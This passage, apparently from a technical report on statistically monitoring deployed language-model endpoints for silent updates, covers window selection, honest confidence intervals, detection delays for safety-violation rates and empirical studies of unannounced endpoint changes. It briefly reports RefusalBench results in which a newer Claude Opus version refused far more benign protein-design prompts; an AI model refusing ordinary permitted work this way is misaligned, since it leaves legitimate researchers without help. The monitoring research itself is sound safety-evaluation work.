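| 40 days | 2.50% | 1.03 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 60 days | 2.33% | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

With the theorem's settings, the estimated bias is zero for every window. The 10-day and 60-day averages differ by 1.67 points, but the method treats differences of up to 3.81 points as noise. It therefore keeps all 60 days and reports 2.33%, the same estimate a tester would get by assuming the model never changed. The method would have estimated some bias in the full record only if the new rate had reached about 7.4%.

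The experiments' settings help only a little. The method now detects bias in the full record, but it still chooses 40 days, 30 of them from before the update, and reports 2.5%. The 10-day and 40-day averages differ by 1.5 points, which is almost exactly what the two noise bounds allow. Adding the bounds is very cautious because the windows share ten days of data, so their errors partly cancel. The standard error of the difference is only 0.36 points, so the method allows a gap of more than four standard errors. The local change-point procedure with a critical value of 5 found this change because it reacts at about 3.2 standard errors and compares parts of the data that don't overlap.

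The theorem holds throughout. The smallest value of bias plus noise bound is 2.78 points, for the full record, and the theorem limits the error to three times that, or 8.3 points. The actual error of 1.67 points is well within this limit, but so is the error of a tester who reports a violation rate of zero without looking at any data.

Guarantees that hold up to a constant are difficult to use here because an error of a few percentage points, though small on a scale from 0 to 1, is larger than the whole violation rate of a fairly safe model. The second term of the noise bound adds to the problem. With the theorem's settings, it is equivalent to about 24 extra violations, whatever the length of the window. At a true rate of 0.1%, that term alone would exceed the rate until the window held about 24,000 responses. In the running example, the tester would need about 75,000 post-update responses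 to guarantee an error of at most one percentage point.

Other window rules offer similar guarantees. Huang and Wang (2025), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, choose the largest window that passes a comparison with every smaller one. The comparison measures how much worse the longer window's solution performs on the shorter window's data. For an average judged by squared error, this equals the squared difference between the two windows' averages. A longer window can still pass after a shorter one has failed, for example because older data pull the average back. Huang and Wang prove near-optimal bounds on the total loss over many periods. In scheduling nurses for New York emergency departments, their rule cut costs by 3% to 64% compared with various benchmarks.

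Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, keep doubling the window until the averages before and after a doubling differ by more than four times a noise bound. Unlike earlier methods, theirs doesn't require a limit on the drift rate to be set in advance. Its error bound is larger by only a log-log factor, which is negligible at any realistic sample size, but its constants are large. With standard constants for a single yes-or-no outcome and a 5% chance of failure, the rule would stop at 2,048 responses only if the average changed by more than 36 percentage points on doubling. In the running example, the stopping condition would never be met, and the rule would keep 8,192 responses, or 41 days.

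Part of the problem is that this noise bound is the same for all violation rates, while the standard deviation of a single outcome is 0.5 at a rate of 50% and only 0.14 at 2%. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) identifies this as a weakness of the earlier result and estimates the noise from the data instead. The paper also describes a matching lower bound, which shows that no method can improve on the trade-off between noise and drift in the worst case, apart from constants and log-log factors. This limit also applies to methods without an explicit window. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) uses wavelets, which represent a series as a sum of patterns at different time scales, and also achieves optimal error rates.

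In practice, a window rule's accuracy depends mostly on its thresholds. Thresholds set by simulation reflect the noise at a plausible violation rate, while the constants in these proofs must hold for every possible distribution.

### Why a stable-looking record can't justify a narrow interval

In the running example, the local change-point procedure chooses eight days, and the usual formula then gives a 95% interval from 3.0% to 5.0%. That interval would be right if the tester had fixed the window in advance and the rate had been constant inside it. But an honest interval must contain today's rate at least 95% of the time for every history that the tester's assumptions allow.

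A 60-day record with a violation rate of 2% throughout is hard to distinguish from one in which the rate rose from 2% to 2.6% ten days ago. In the second record, T is only 1.4 at the true date of the change when the counts equal their expected values, and it exceeds 5 there in about 7% of runs, so a tester will usually treat both records as stable. The usual confidence interval from all 60 days is about half a percentage point wide. It contains today's rate 95% of the time in the first record, but only about 4% of the time in the second, where it is centred on about 2.1%.

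The tester can't fix this by widening the interval whenever a record shows signs of a change, because the second record usually shows none. If an interval is narrow enough to take full advantage of the stable record, it must be too narrow for the second record, because the two look similar.

Low (1997), in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, gives the general form of this argument. If an interval misses the truth with probability at most α for every allowed distribution, then

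expected length ≥ (1 − α − ε/4) × ω(ε)

Here ω(ε) is the largest difference in the estimated quantity between the true distribution and any allowed distribution within distance ε of it. The distance ranges from 0, when the two distributions produce the same kind of data, to 2, when the data always distinguish them. With α = 0.05 and ε = 1, the interval's average length must be at least 70% of ω(1). An honest interval has to extend to the values that the data can't rule out, even when the true history is perfectly stable.

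The 59 earlier days of data can greatly improve the estimate, but they can hardly shorten an honest confidence interval. Unless the tester assumes otherwise, the provider could have silently updated the model this morning, and then only today's 200 responses would be evidence about the new rate. A rough calculation suggests that, even for a record with a constant rate of 2%, an honest 95% interval must average at least about 3 percentage points wide. The ordinary interval is 3.9 points wide from today's responses alone and 0.5 points wide from the full record.

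Low notes that an estimate may adapt well while it is "impossible to make a data dependent claim on how well you have done". *An Adaptation Theory for Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* (Cai and Low, 2004) generalizes this result and gives the shortest achievable interval length up to a constant. If an interval for a function's value at one point must allow for rough functions, it can't shrink at a faster rate when the true function is smooth. *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation*, a 2012 review, describes adaptation as "essentially impossible" for confidence intervals in many common cases. Cai and Low's 2005 paper adds that centring an interval on an adaptive estimate generally leads to poor coverage or unnecessary length. A tester who puts error bars around the average of a selected window is centring an interval in this way.

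There are exceptions when the tester knows the shape of the history. Cai, Low and Xia (2013), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals for Regression Functions under Shape Constraints*, construct intervals that adapt when the function only rises, only falls or is convex. If a violation rate could only fall, the average over any past window would be at least as high as today's rate in expectation, so an upper confidence limit for that average would also be valid for today's rate. But updates can also make a model less safe, and a tester who assumed that the rate never rises would be ignoring the main danger.

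### Intervals after estimating the date of a change

Elliott and Müller (2008), in *Pre and Post Break Parameter Inference*, show that ordinary confidence intervals can be unreliable when the same data determine where the window begins. They study a series with a single change at an unknown date. If the analyst estimates that date by least squares, discards the earlier data and computes an ordinary 95% interval from the rest, the interval can miss the true value about 29% of the time instead of 5%.

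The worst case is a moderate change near the end of the record. On a 60-day record with 200 responses a day, this would be a rise from 2% to about 2.3% nine days ago. Testing for a change first, and using the whole record if the test finds nothing, makes the problem considerably worse. The analysis also assumes, as a tester cannot, that the change didn't happen in the last 15% of the data, so some recent data is always safe to use.

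Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2021), in *Inference after estimation of breaks*, likewise warn that ignoring the uncertainty in an estimated break can be severely misleading, and develop methods that account for it. The problem remains after conditioning on an alarm. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* reports simulations in which an older interval for the new level after an alarm contained the true level too rarely. The paper's own interval exceeded its target coverage but was longer.

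### What a valid interval costs

One remedy is to assume a limit on how much the rate can have changed. If the tester is willing to assume that a window's expected average is within b of today's rate, the interval

window average ± (b + 1.96 standard errors)

is valid. With smoothness assumptions, the extra width can be small. Armstrong and Kolesár (2016), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, show that in a common case it is enough to replace 1.96 with 2.18. That figure relies on a limit on how sharply the function can bend, and an update that replaces one model with another can break any such limit.

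The data can't supply b, since that would be another way of learning the bias. In the running example, a tester who looked at the 60-day record and chose b = 0.5 points would report an interval from 1.6% to 3.1%, which misses the true rate of 4%. Freeman (2026), in *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals*, shows that even with a correct b, such an interval can't be relied on to exclude a wrong value within 2b of the truth, and that no other honest method avoids this. With b = 0.5 points, a tester checking whether a model meets a 3% limit couldn't count on ruling out 3% when the true rate was 2.1%, however many prompts they sent. Freeman recommends reporting this "dead zone" beside the interval.

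Another remedy is to widen the interval until it covers the worst case. In Elliott and Müller's setting, this means replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 with about 4.9. Purely as an illustration, applying this to the 8-day window gives an interval from 1.6% to 6.4%, compared with 1.3% to 6.7% from today's responses alone. Elliott and Müller also construct a more efficient test. It is almost the same as the ordinary test when there is strong evidence of a large change, and switches to a more conservative likelihood-ratio test otherwise. In their example on US productivity growth, the resulting interval was only slightly wider than the naive one, but the method still requires a single change that isn't too recent.

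A tester can also estimate the average violation rate over the last 60 days instead of the current rate. The full record's interval of 2.1% to 2.6% is valid for that average. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) takes this approach to the error rate of prediction sets. Its guarantees apply to averages over windows whose lengths are set before monitoring starts, because the error rate at the moment of a shift can be close to 100%. Such an average is useful for measuring past exposure to harmful responses, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe today.

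The remaining option is to collect fresh data after choosing the window. If the tester sends 1,600 new prompts today and uses only those responses, the interval is about as precise as one from the 8-day window, and it is valid whatever happened before today. This requires only that the prompts are independent and that the model doesn't change during the test. The drawback is that the tester has to send eight days' worth of prompts in one day. The older data can help the tester choose the sample size. An interval of plus or minus one percentage point takes about 1,500 responses if the rate is near 4%, and about 750 if it is near 2%.

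Setting aside half of each past day's responses takes fewer resources but doesn't protect against missed updates. The tester could choose the window with one half and compute the interval from the other, so that the same random fluctuations don't influence both. But if the tester misses an update in the first half, the second half will contain the same mixture of old and new responses, and its interval will be centred on the wrong rate.

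## How small a change in a safety metric can it detect?

After an update, the procedure averages results from the old and new models until it detects the change. How long detection takes depends on the size of the change, how common violations are and how many prompts the tester sends. It can take months for a model that rarely breaks its policy.

### The detection condition

Suppose the violation rate was p_old for a long time and then changed to p_new, and the tester has collected n responses since. If a split falls exactly at the update, the older part is so large that the pooled rate is almost p_old. The older part then contributes almost nothing to the test statistic, which is approximately

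T ≈ n × K(p_new, p_old)

where K is the divergence between the two rates. Each new response adds K to the evidence on average, so T reaches a critical value z after about z/K responses.

Real counts vary, so reliable detection takes a margin above z. Spokoiny proves a result of this form for volatility. Let N be the number of observations in the comparison window, and d² the average divergence per observation that remains after fitting the best single rate to both parts. If

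N × d² ≥ C(z + m)

then the procedure fails to reject the first window containing the change with probability at most 4e^(−m). The constant C is at least 2 and depends on how widely the volatility can range. The result assumes a single change in the comparison window.

For a change of fixed size, the condition holds after a finite number of observations. For small changes, the delay grows as one over the square of the change. With violation rates, K is then close to Δ²/(2p(1 − p)), where p is the old rate and Δ the change, so

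n ≈ 2z × p(1 − p)/Δ²

Halving the change therefore takes about four times as many responses.

### Sample sizes for violation rates

The table shows how many responses it takes for T to reach 5, using the exact divergence, expected counts and a very long record from before the update.

| Old rate | New rate | Responses after the update | Days at 200 a day | Expected violations among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
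| 2% | 2.5% | 8,460 | 42 | 211 |
| 2% | 3% | 2,260 | 11 | 68 |
| 2% | 4% | 630 | 3.2 | 25 |
| 2% | 10% | 59 | 0.3 | 6 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,280 | 6.4 | 26 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 12,900 | 65 | 26 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1,230 | 6.2 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 129,000 | 647 | 26 |

A doubling of the violation rate becomes detectable after about 26 violations, whatever the old rate, but these take longer to accumulate when the model is safer. After ten days at 200 prompts a day, the rate must have risen from 2% to about 3.1% for T to reach 5.

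Violation rates well below 0.1% are realistic. OpenAI estimated that 0.0466% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs on representative traffic would violate its harassment policy, before counting other safeguards. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 27,800 responses, or 139 days in the running example. On the difficult prompts that OpenAI uses for its benchmarks, rates of about 3% are common, and detecting a doubling from 3.3% takes only about 375 responses. Difficult prompts are therefore much better for detecting updates, provided that the update also affects the model's responses to them.

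Detecting a modest change takes many responses, even when violations are common. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sent the same safety prompts to a model many times at different settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. The failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. If a provider silently raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7 and fresh prompts showed the same rates, T would take about 3,300 responses to reach 5.

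A tester may be able to estimate the rate of very rare violations with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries produce a harmful output only after 10,000 or more attempts. The paper uses importance sampling, drawing responses from a deliberately unsafe model and reweighting them to estimate how often the target model would produce them. This took 5% as many samples as ordinary sampling. But the reweighting depends on how probable each response is under the target model, which a tester can't always learn through an endpoint.

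### Why the real delay is longer

The sample sizes in the table give only about an even chance of detection, because random variation leaves T below its expected level about half the time. For a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, the tester needs about 1,350 responses, or nearly seven days of testing. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 27,000 responses.

The table also assumes unlimited old data, but each test uses data only from within the next larger window. If each window is twice as long as the last, there is one to three times as much old data as new when the tested window first includes the update. For a rise from 2% to 4%, T then reaches 5 after 900 to 1,430 new responses, depending on where the update falls.

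At Spokoiny's growth rate of 1.25, each comparison has only 25% to 56% as much old data as new, and the number of responses required rises to between 2,000 and 3,800. Growing the windows slowly lets the procedure keep more of a stable stretch, but makes each comparison much weaker. A tester could keep the closely spaced windows and compare each with a longer stretch of history, but would have to simulate new critical values.

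Spokoiny's condition is even stricter. If each window is twice as long as the one before and the constant C has its smallest possible value, 2, the comparison window needs about 13,500 responses to guarantee a 95% chance of detecting the change in violation rate. Between 3,400 and 6,700 of those responses must come from after the update. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it doesn't describe typical performance.

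All these figures assume independent responses. With prompts as clustered as those in Miller's reading-comprehension example, they would be about nine times as large.

A different detector could not avoid most of this delay. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reviews a lower bound that applies to every detection procedure. If the average time to a false alarm is at least γ observations, the worst average delay is at least about ln(γ)/K for large γ. With 200 prompts a day and an average of one year to a false alarm, γ is 73,000, and the bound for a rise from 2% to 4% is about 1,410 responses, or seven days. The CUSUM procedure comes close to this limit, but it must be given both rates in advance. It adds up the evidence for the new rate over the old one and resets to zero whenever the total becomes negative.

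### What the tester reports during the delay

Suppose the tester has a long record with a rate of 2%, and the rate rises to 4% after an update. The next table shows how the procedure behaves after the update, using expected counts, windows of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 60 days, and a critical value of 5.

| Full days since the update | Largest T in any test | Window kept | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
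| 1 | 0.41 | 32 days | 2.06% |
| 2 | 1.40 | 32 days | 2.13% |
| 3 | 2.70 | 32 days | 2.19% |
| 4 | 3.40 | 32 days | 2.25% |
| 5 | 5.03 | 4 days | 4.00% |

For four days the tester reports a rate close to the old one, with a standard error of less than 0.2 percentage points. On the fifth day the estimate jumps to the correct value. In practice the jump may come later, because T is only just above the critical value that day and rises to only 5.6 by the eighth. On the ninth day, the 32-day comparison window comes into use and T reaches about 9.5.

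The estimate responds slowly because the window is long. One full day after the update, only one of the window's 32 days comes from the new model. The procedure also accepts its shortest window without a test, so a change inside that window can be detected only through its effect on longer ones. If the rate jumped from 2% to 10%, a test that split the data exactly at the update could detect the jump after about 59 responses, or seven hours of testing. With daily windows, no test splits the data one day back, and the largest T after a full day is only about 4.4, so the procedure would probably still accept the 32-day window and report about 2.25%.

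Windows measured in hours would shorten this unprotected period, but the tester would still have little data from the new model. In the first hour after an update, a tester who sends 200 prompts a day has eight or nine responses from it. At a 10% violation rate, the most likely number of violations among them is zero. To detect changes in the first hours, the tester has to send more prompts during them, and because updates are unannounced, that means sending more prompts all the time.

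### A change confined to one type of prompt

An update may affect only some topics or some ways of asking. If a type of prompt makes up a share w of the test and its violation rate rises by δ, the overall rate rises by only w × δ. Because the detection delay depends on the square of the overall change, a large change in a small share of the prompts can go undetected for a long time.

Suppose one type of prompt makes up 5% of the total and its violation rate jumps from 2% to 10%, while the rate for all other prompts stays at 2%. The overall rate rises to 2.4%, and T takes about 13,000 responses, or 65 days, to reach 5. A tester who tracks that type separately needs only about 59 of its responses, which take six days to collect at ten a day.

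*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example from announced versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. It uses 141 prompts about protein design, in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set share a task but name different target proteins, so that one prompt is benign, one borderline and one dual-use (open to both legitimate and harmful use). Each version received every prompt five times. The metric is the share of responses that refuse the request, so a rise on benign prompts means the model is less useful to legitimate researchers.

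| Prompts | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% |

By majority vote over the five responses, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Of these, 21 were benign and two were borderline. The refusal rate rose by 16 percentage points overall and by 43 on benign prompts.

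This change was large enough to detect from either the overall refusal rate or the benign prompts alone. If the prompts had been fresh and independent, with equal numbers of each type, T would have reached 5 after about 60 responses overall or 13 benign ones. Comparisons on reused prompts follow different rules. From the overall rate alone, however, a tester might have wrongly concluded that the model had become more cautious about dangerous requests. It already refused every dual-use prompt before the update, and the increase came almost entirely from harmless ones.

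Changes can also cancel in an average. If violations rise on one type of prompt and fall by the same number on another, the overall rate stays constant and no amount of data will reveal the change.

When the prompt set is fixed, summaries other than the average violation rate can help detect small changes. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) run each prompt repeatedly and estimate its probability of producing a violation. They can then report the highest probability for any prompt, or the number of prompts whose probability exceeds a threshold. If none of 200 prompts produced violations and then one began to produce them every time, the average would rise by only half a percentage point, but the highest probability would go from 0 to 1. To limit the number of runs, they choose each next prompt by how much running it should reduce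 the uncertainty. On two tests of AI agents, this took 43–44% fewer runs than sampling all prompts equally. It gave little advantage on a set of 100 harmful requests, because the model treated nearly all of them the same way.

### Several metrics at once

Safety reports usually cover many categories, and an update may change only a few. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.5 Instant and the previous production model in any category of disallowed content except gore and sexual content. A tester who tracks categories separately could keep the old data for the categories that didn't change.

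Tracking metrics separately requires more tests, which leads to more false alarms. In the running example, a critical value of 5 limits the chance of a false alarm to about 5% for one metric on one day. With 20 independent metrics, the chance of at least one false alarm that day could be as high as 64%. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a system that tracks refusals on 421 topics, where the same critical value could produce about 21 false alarms a day on average.

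Raising the critical value solves this but delays detection moderately. To keep the chance of any false alarm on a given day below 5%, the tester needs a critical value of about 7.8 for 20 metrics and 10.7 for 421. The expected delay grows in the same proportion, so it roughly doubles with 421 metrics. Dividing the prompts among the metrics delays detection far more. If a tester splits 200 daily prompts equally among 20 categories, each gets ten a day. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% in one category then takes about 980 responses in that category, or 98 days.

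Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that a detector with a finite average time to a false alarm will eventually raise one even if nothing changes. If the tester stops and reports then, every change in the report is false. They therefore limit the error relative to the expected length of monitoring. For K metrics and an error level β, their simplest rule declares a change when a metric's evidence exceeds K/β. The evidence grows exponentially after a change, so the number of metrics adds only a logarithmic term to the detection delay. A second rule lowers the threshold when the evidence is strong for several metrics at once, and still limits the expected share of false discoveries. Neither rule requires the metrics to be independent.

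Detecting that something has changed takes less evidence than identifying which metrics changed. With 20 independent metrics, a tester could compare the sum of their T statistics with a critical value of about 22, which has the same false-alarm rate per split as a value of 5 for one metric. The sum averages about 10 when nothing has changed, so an update has to add about 12. If the update affects all 20 metrics equally, each has to contribute only 0.6. If it affects one metric, that metric has to contribute all 12, and testing each metric separately, with a critical value of 7.8, would detect the change faster. Halme and Koivunen found the same pattern in simulations with 100 data streams, where methods designed for changes in a few streams were fastest when one stream changed but lost their advantage as more streams were affected.

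The tester must also decide whether the metrics should share a window, so that a change in any metric shortens the window for all of them. Sharing makes sense if the provider has replaced the whole model, because the tester can detect an update from a common type of violation long before a rare one. But a false alarm in one metric then discards data for every other metric, so a shared window needs the higher critical values.

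Sharing one window across metrics can also make the estimate of a rare violation less accurate. Suppose an update doubles one violation rate from 2% to 4% and another from 0.1% to 0.2%, and five days later the change in the first rate causes the shared window to be cut to four days. The estimate of the rarer violation now uses 800 responses and has a standard error of 0.16 percentage points. With its own 32-day window, its typical error would be only about 0.09 points, even though most of the data come from the old model. But nearly all of that error is bias, so the longer window would consistently make the model look safer than it is. A tester can estimate each rate from its own window and still treat a change in any metric as a warning about the others.

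### When a missed rise costs more than a false alarm

A false alarm only makes the estimate noisier, but if the procedure misses a rise in violations, users keep receiving harmful responses while the tester reports that the model is safer than it is. Missing a rise is usually worse, yet the standard critical values limit only false alarms. Testers calculate these values by simulating data with a constant violation rate, so the values don't account for the harm caused by late detection.

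A tester can instead start from the longest acceptable delay. If the tester wants at least an even chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% within two days, T has to reach the critical value within 400 responses. With a long old record, T will be about 3.2 by then, so the critical value can't be higher than that. The tester can then simulate stable data to see how many false alarms that critical value causes, and send more prompts if there are too many.

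The tester can also use a lower critical value for rises than for falls, because missing a fall makes the estimate too high, which is the safer mistake. For example, the critical value could be 3 for splits where the recent rate is higher and stay at 5 for the rest. If the rate doubles from 2% and the old record is long, T reaches 3 after about 380 responses, compared with 630 to reach 5. However, false alarms for rises become about nine times as frequent at any given split. Over the 31 splits in the running example, the chance of at least one such false alarm on a given day could be as high as 22%, compared with 2.4% before. These false alarms also push the reported rate upwards, because they happen when recent results are worse than usual by chance.

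A tester who only needs to know whether the violation rate has exceeded a fixed limit can test against that limit directly. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a one-sided test for this. The tester registers a reference rate in advance, and the test combines the evidence for many possible higher rates. The false alarm probability stays bounded over the whole monitoring period, even if results are not independent, as long as the chance of a violation, given all earlier results, never exceeds the reference rate. Clustered prompts can break that condition because one violation may make the next more likely. The test also accumulates evidence from the start of monitoring, so a long safe period can delay detection of a later rise.

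Decision theory can explicitly weigh false alarms against delays in detection. Halme and Koivunen describe a criterion proposed by Albert Shiryaev, which multiplies the expected delay by a penalty per unit of time and adds the probability of a false alarm. It requires an assumption about how often changes occur. They also describe H. Vincent Poor's version of CUSUM, for cases where the penalty for delay grows exponentially, as it might if early harm leads to more harm. That version adds a small constant to the running total at every step, so it raises an alarm sooner.

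How much a false alarm matters depends on what the tester does next. If the tester responds only by running a fresh batch of prompts, a false alarm means about 750 extra prompts, enough to measure a rate near 2% to within one percentage point. A tester who can run that many every week or two can use a much lower critical value than one who reports every alarm as a change in the model.

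## What do records of unannounced changes show?

How much a tester gains from choosing a window depends on how often deployed models change. The choice is easiest when each change happens all at once. Researchers who monitored 189 endpoints found about one large unannounced change per endpoint every 14 months, though the rate varied widely between providers. Some of the best-documented changes did not happen all at once.

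### Monitoring a single token

A language model writes text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before choosing a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. Chauvin and colleagues use these log probabilities to detect changes. They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

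These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, because providers process requests in batches of different sizes and on different machines. The method therefore compares averages over two groups of responses, such as yesterday's and today's:

S = (1/m) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two groups, and the sum covers all m tokens that appear in either group. If a response doesn't list one of these tokens, the method assigns that token the lowest log probability listed in the response, since the true value can't be higher.

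A permutation test then checks whether S is larger than noise would explain. It shuffles the responses into two random groups many times and recalculates S each time. If the model hasn't changed, the real grouping is no different from a random one, so S should rarely exceed nearly all the shuffled values.

To measure the one-token method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues took five small models whose weights anyone can download and made 58 altered versions of each, by training the model further, adding noise to its weights or deleting some of them. A test on an altered model gave a higher S than a test on the original about 92% of the time. The figure was 88% for a method that scores answers to 100 algebra questions and 67% for one that compares longer pieces of text. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly monitoring costs $0.14 a year with the one-token method, compared with $332 and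 $146 for the other two.

### Thirty-seven changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored the 189 endpoints, which belong to 10 providers, every hour for more than four months. They tracked some endpoints for only part of that time, with an average of about 12 weeks per endpoint.

They had no list of real changes to check their results against, so they used a strict rule. For each hour, they calculated S between two adjacent groups of 24 responses, comparing about one day with the next. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7.

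The rule flagged 37 changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, an endpoint-year is one endpoint tracked for a year, or several tracked for shorter periods that add up to a year.

| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
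| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

Many of the differences between providers could be chance. xAI's single change in 2.8 endpoint-years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to two a year. The gap between Fireworks and OpenAI is too large to put down to chance. If their true rates were equal and the changes independent, all nine of the changes recorded at the two providers would fall at Fireworks only about once in 7,000 times. OpenAI's endpoints may still change sometimes, since a true rate of 0.43 a year would produce no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years about 5% of the time.

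Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. These models' published weights stay the same, so the hosting companies probably changed their software, hardware or settings, or substituted another model. Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

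If changes occur at random, about 13% of 60-day records contain at least one change at the average rate of 0.86 a year, and about 30% do at Fireworks' rate. In the running example, the procedure takes about five days to detect that the violation rate has doubled from 2% to 4%. The chance that an endpoint changed within the last five days is about 1.2% at the average rate and 3% at Fireworks'.

However, changes cluster to some extent. Hermes 4 405B on Nebius changed three times between August and October 2025. A tester who has just found a change at an endpoint may have more reason than usual to expect another.

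### What the count leaves out

The true number of changes is probably higher, because the rule used on live endpoints was far less sensitive than the method was in the laboratory, where it could detect a single step of further training. On a live endpoint, an update that moved every listed token's probability by 50% would have given an S of only about 0.4, well below the threshold. The rule also compares one day with the next, so it would miss a gradual change. The 37 changes are therefore all abrupt, and they can't be used to estimate what share of all changes are abrupt.

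Some changes that matter for safety wouldn't affect S. A provider could loosen an output filter, and the reply to "x" would stay the same. A new default temperature wouldn't affect S either, because temperature is applied only after the model has produced its log probabilities. Yet Broadwater's experiment, described above, found more safety failures at higher temperatures. S also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of endpoints returned them when Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers.

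The flagged changes may also have had no effect on safety. In one case at Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the system splits text into tokens. Chauvin and colleagues didn't measure violation rates, so the study doesn't show whether any of the 37 changes made a model more or less safe. They recommend the method as a cheap first check that prompts closer investigation.

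### Monitoring without log probabilities

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of monitoring to endpoints that return only text. At temperature zero, a model should always choose its most probable token. But for some inputs, which Chauvin and colleagues call border inputs, two tokens are so nearly tied that the reply varies between attempts. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and then one of the two tokens appears every time.

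They find border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those whose replies differ. This worked on 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried. To monitor an endpoint, they then send up to five border inputs three times each and compare the replies with 50 reference replies collected at the start. Hourly monitoring costs about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best earlier text-only method costs $67 and is slightly less accurate.

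They checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days. They measured change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and one of them rises to 1, the distance is 0.5. They counted a change when the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days.

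Eight endpoints met this test. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, even though changes in the first or last four days couldn't count. But so few changes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.0 to 4.7 per endpoint-year, and the two studies covered different endpoints.

Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with about twice as many parameters. Customers who read the changelog would have known about the change. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin argues that small changes are fine but that providers should disclose them so users can check whether their applications still work.

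The four-day rule again selects changes that look like clean breaks. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, report an endpoint that never settled. Most of them work at Project VAIL, which runs the monitoring system they describe. Every few hours, the system sends an endpoint 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and compares the replies with an earlier baseline. Once there is enough evidence of a difference, it records a change and starts a new baseline.

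In November 2025, the system monitored several companies that hosted the same open-weight model, Kimi K2. It flagged a change at nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint, but none at Moonshot, which created the model. DeepInfra probably did not update the model every few hours. Leshin and colleagues note that a provider may send requests to machines that behave differently, which can make an endpoint constantly unstable even without an update. In another case, the hosting company Parasail confirmed that a flagged change came from switching hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

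### Twelve models during an election

These methods detect changes but reveal little about what changed. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) instead collected full answers for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*. From 23 July to 12 November 2024, they asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions about the US presidential election almost every day. This cost about $33,500, not counting donated credits.

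The researchers wrote 573 basic questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" added. Of these, 158 had answers that shouldn't depend on the news, such as how the election process works. The other 415 were about things that could change during the campaign, such as who would win. If a model's answers to the first group shift, the likely cause is a change in the model or the system around it. Eight of the models had no internet access, so the news couldn't affect their answers to either group.

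To track changes, Cen and colleagues converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They measured how far each day's answer was from the model's average answer to the same question over the whole period.

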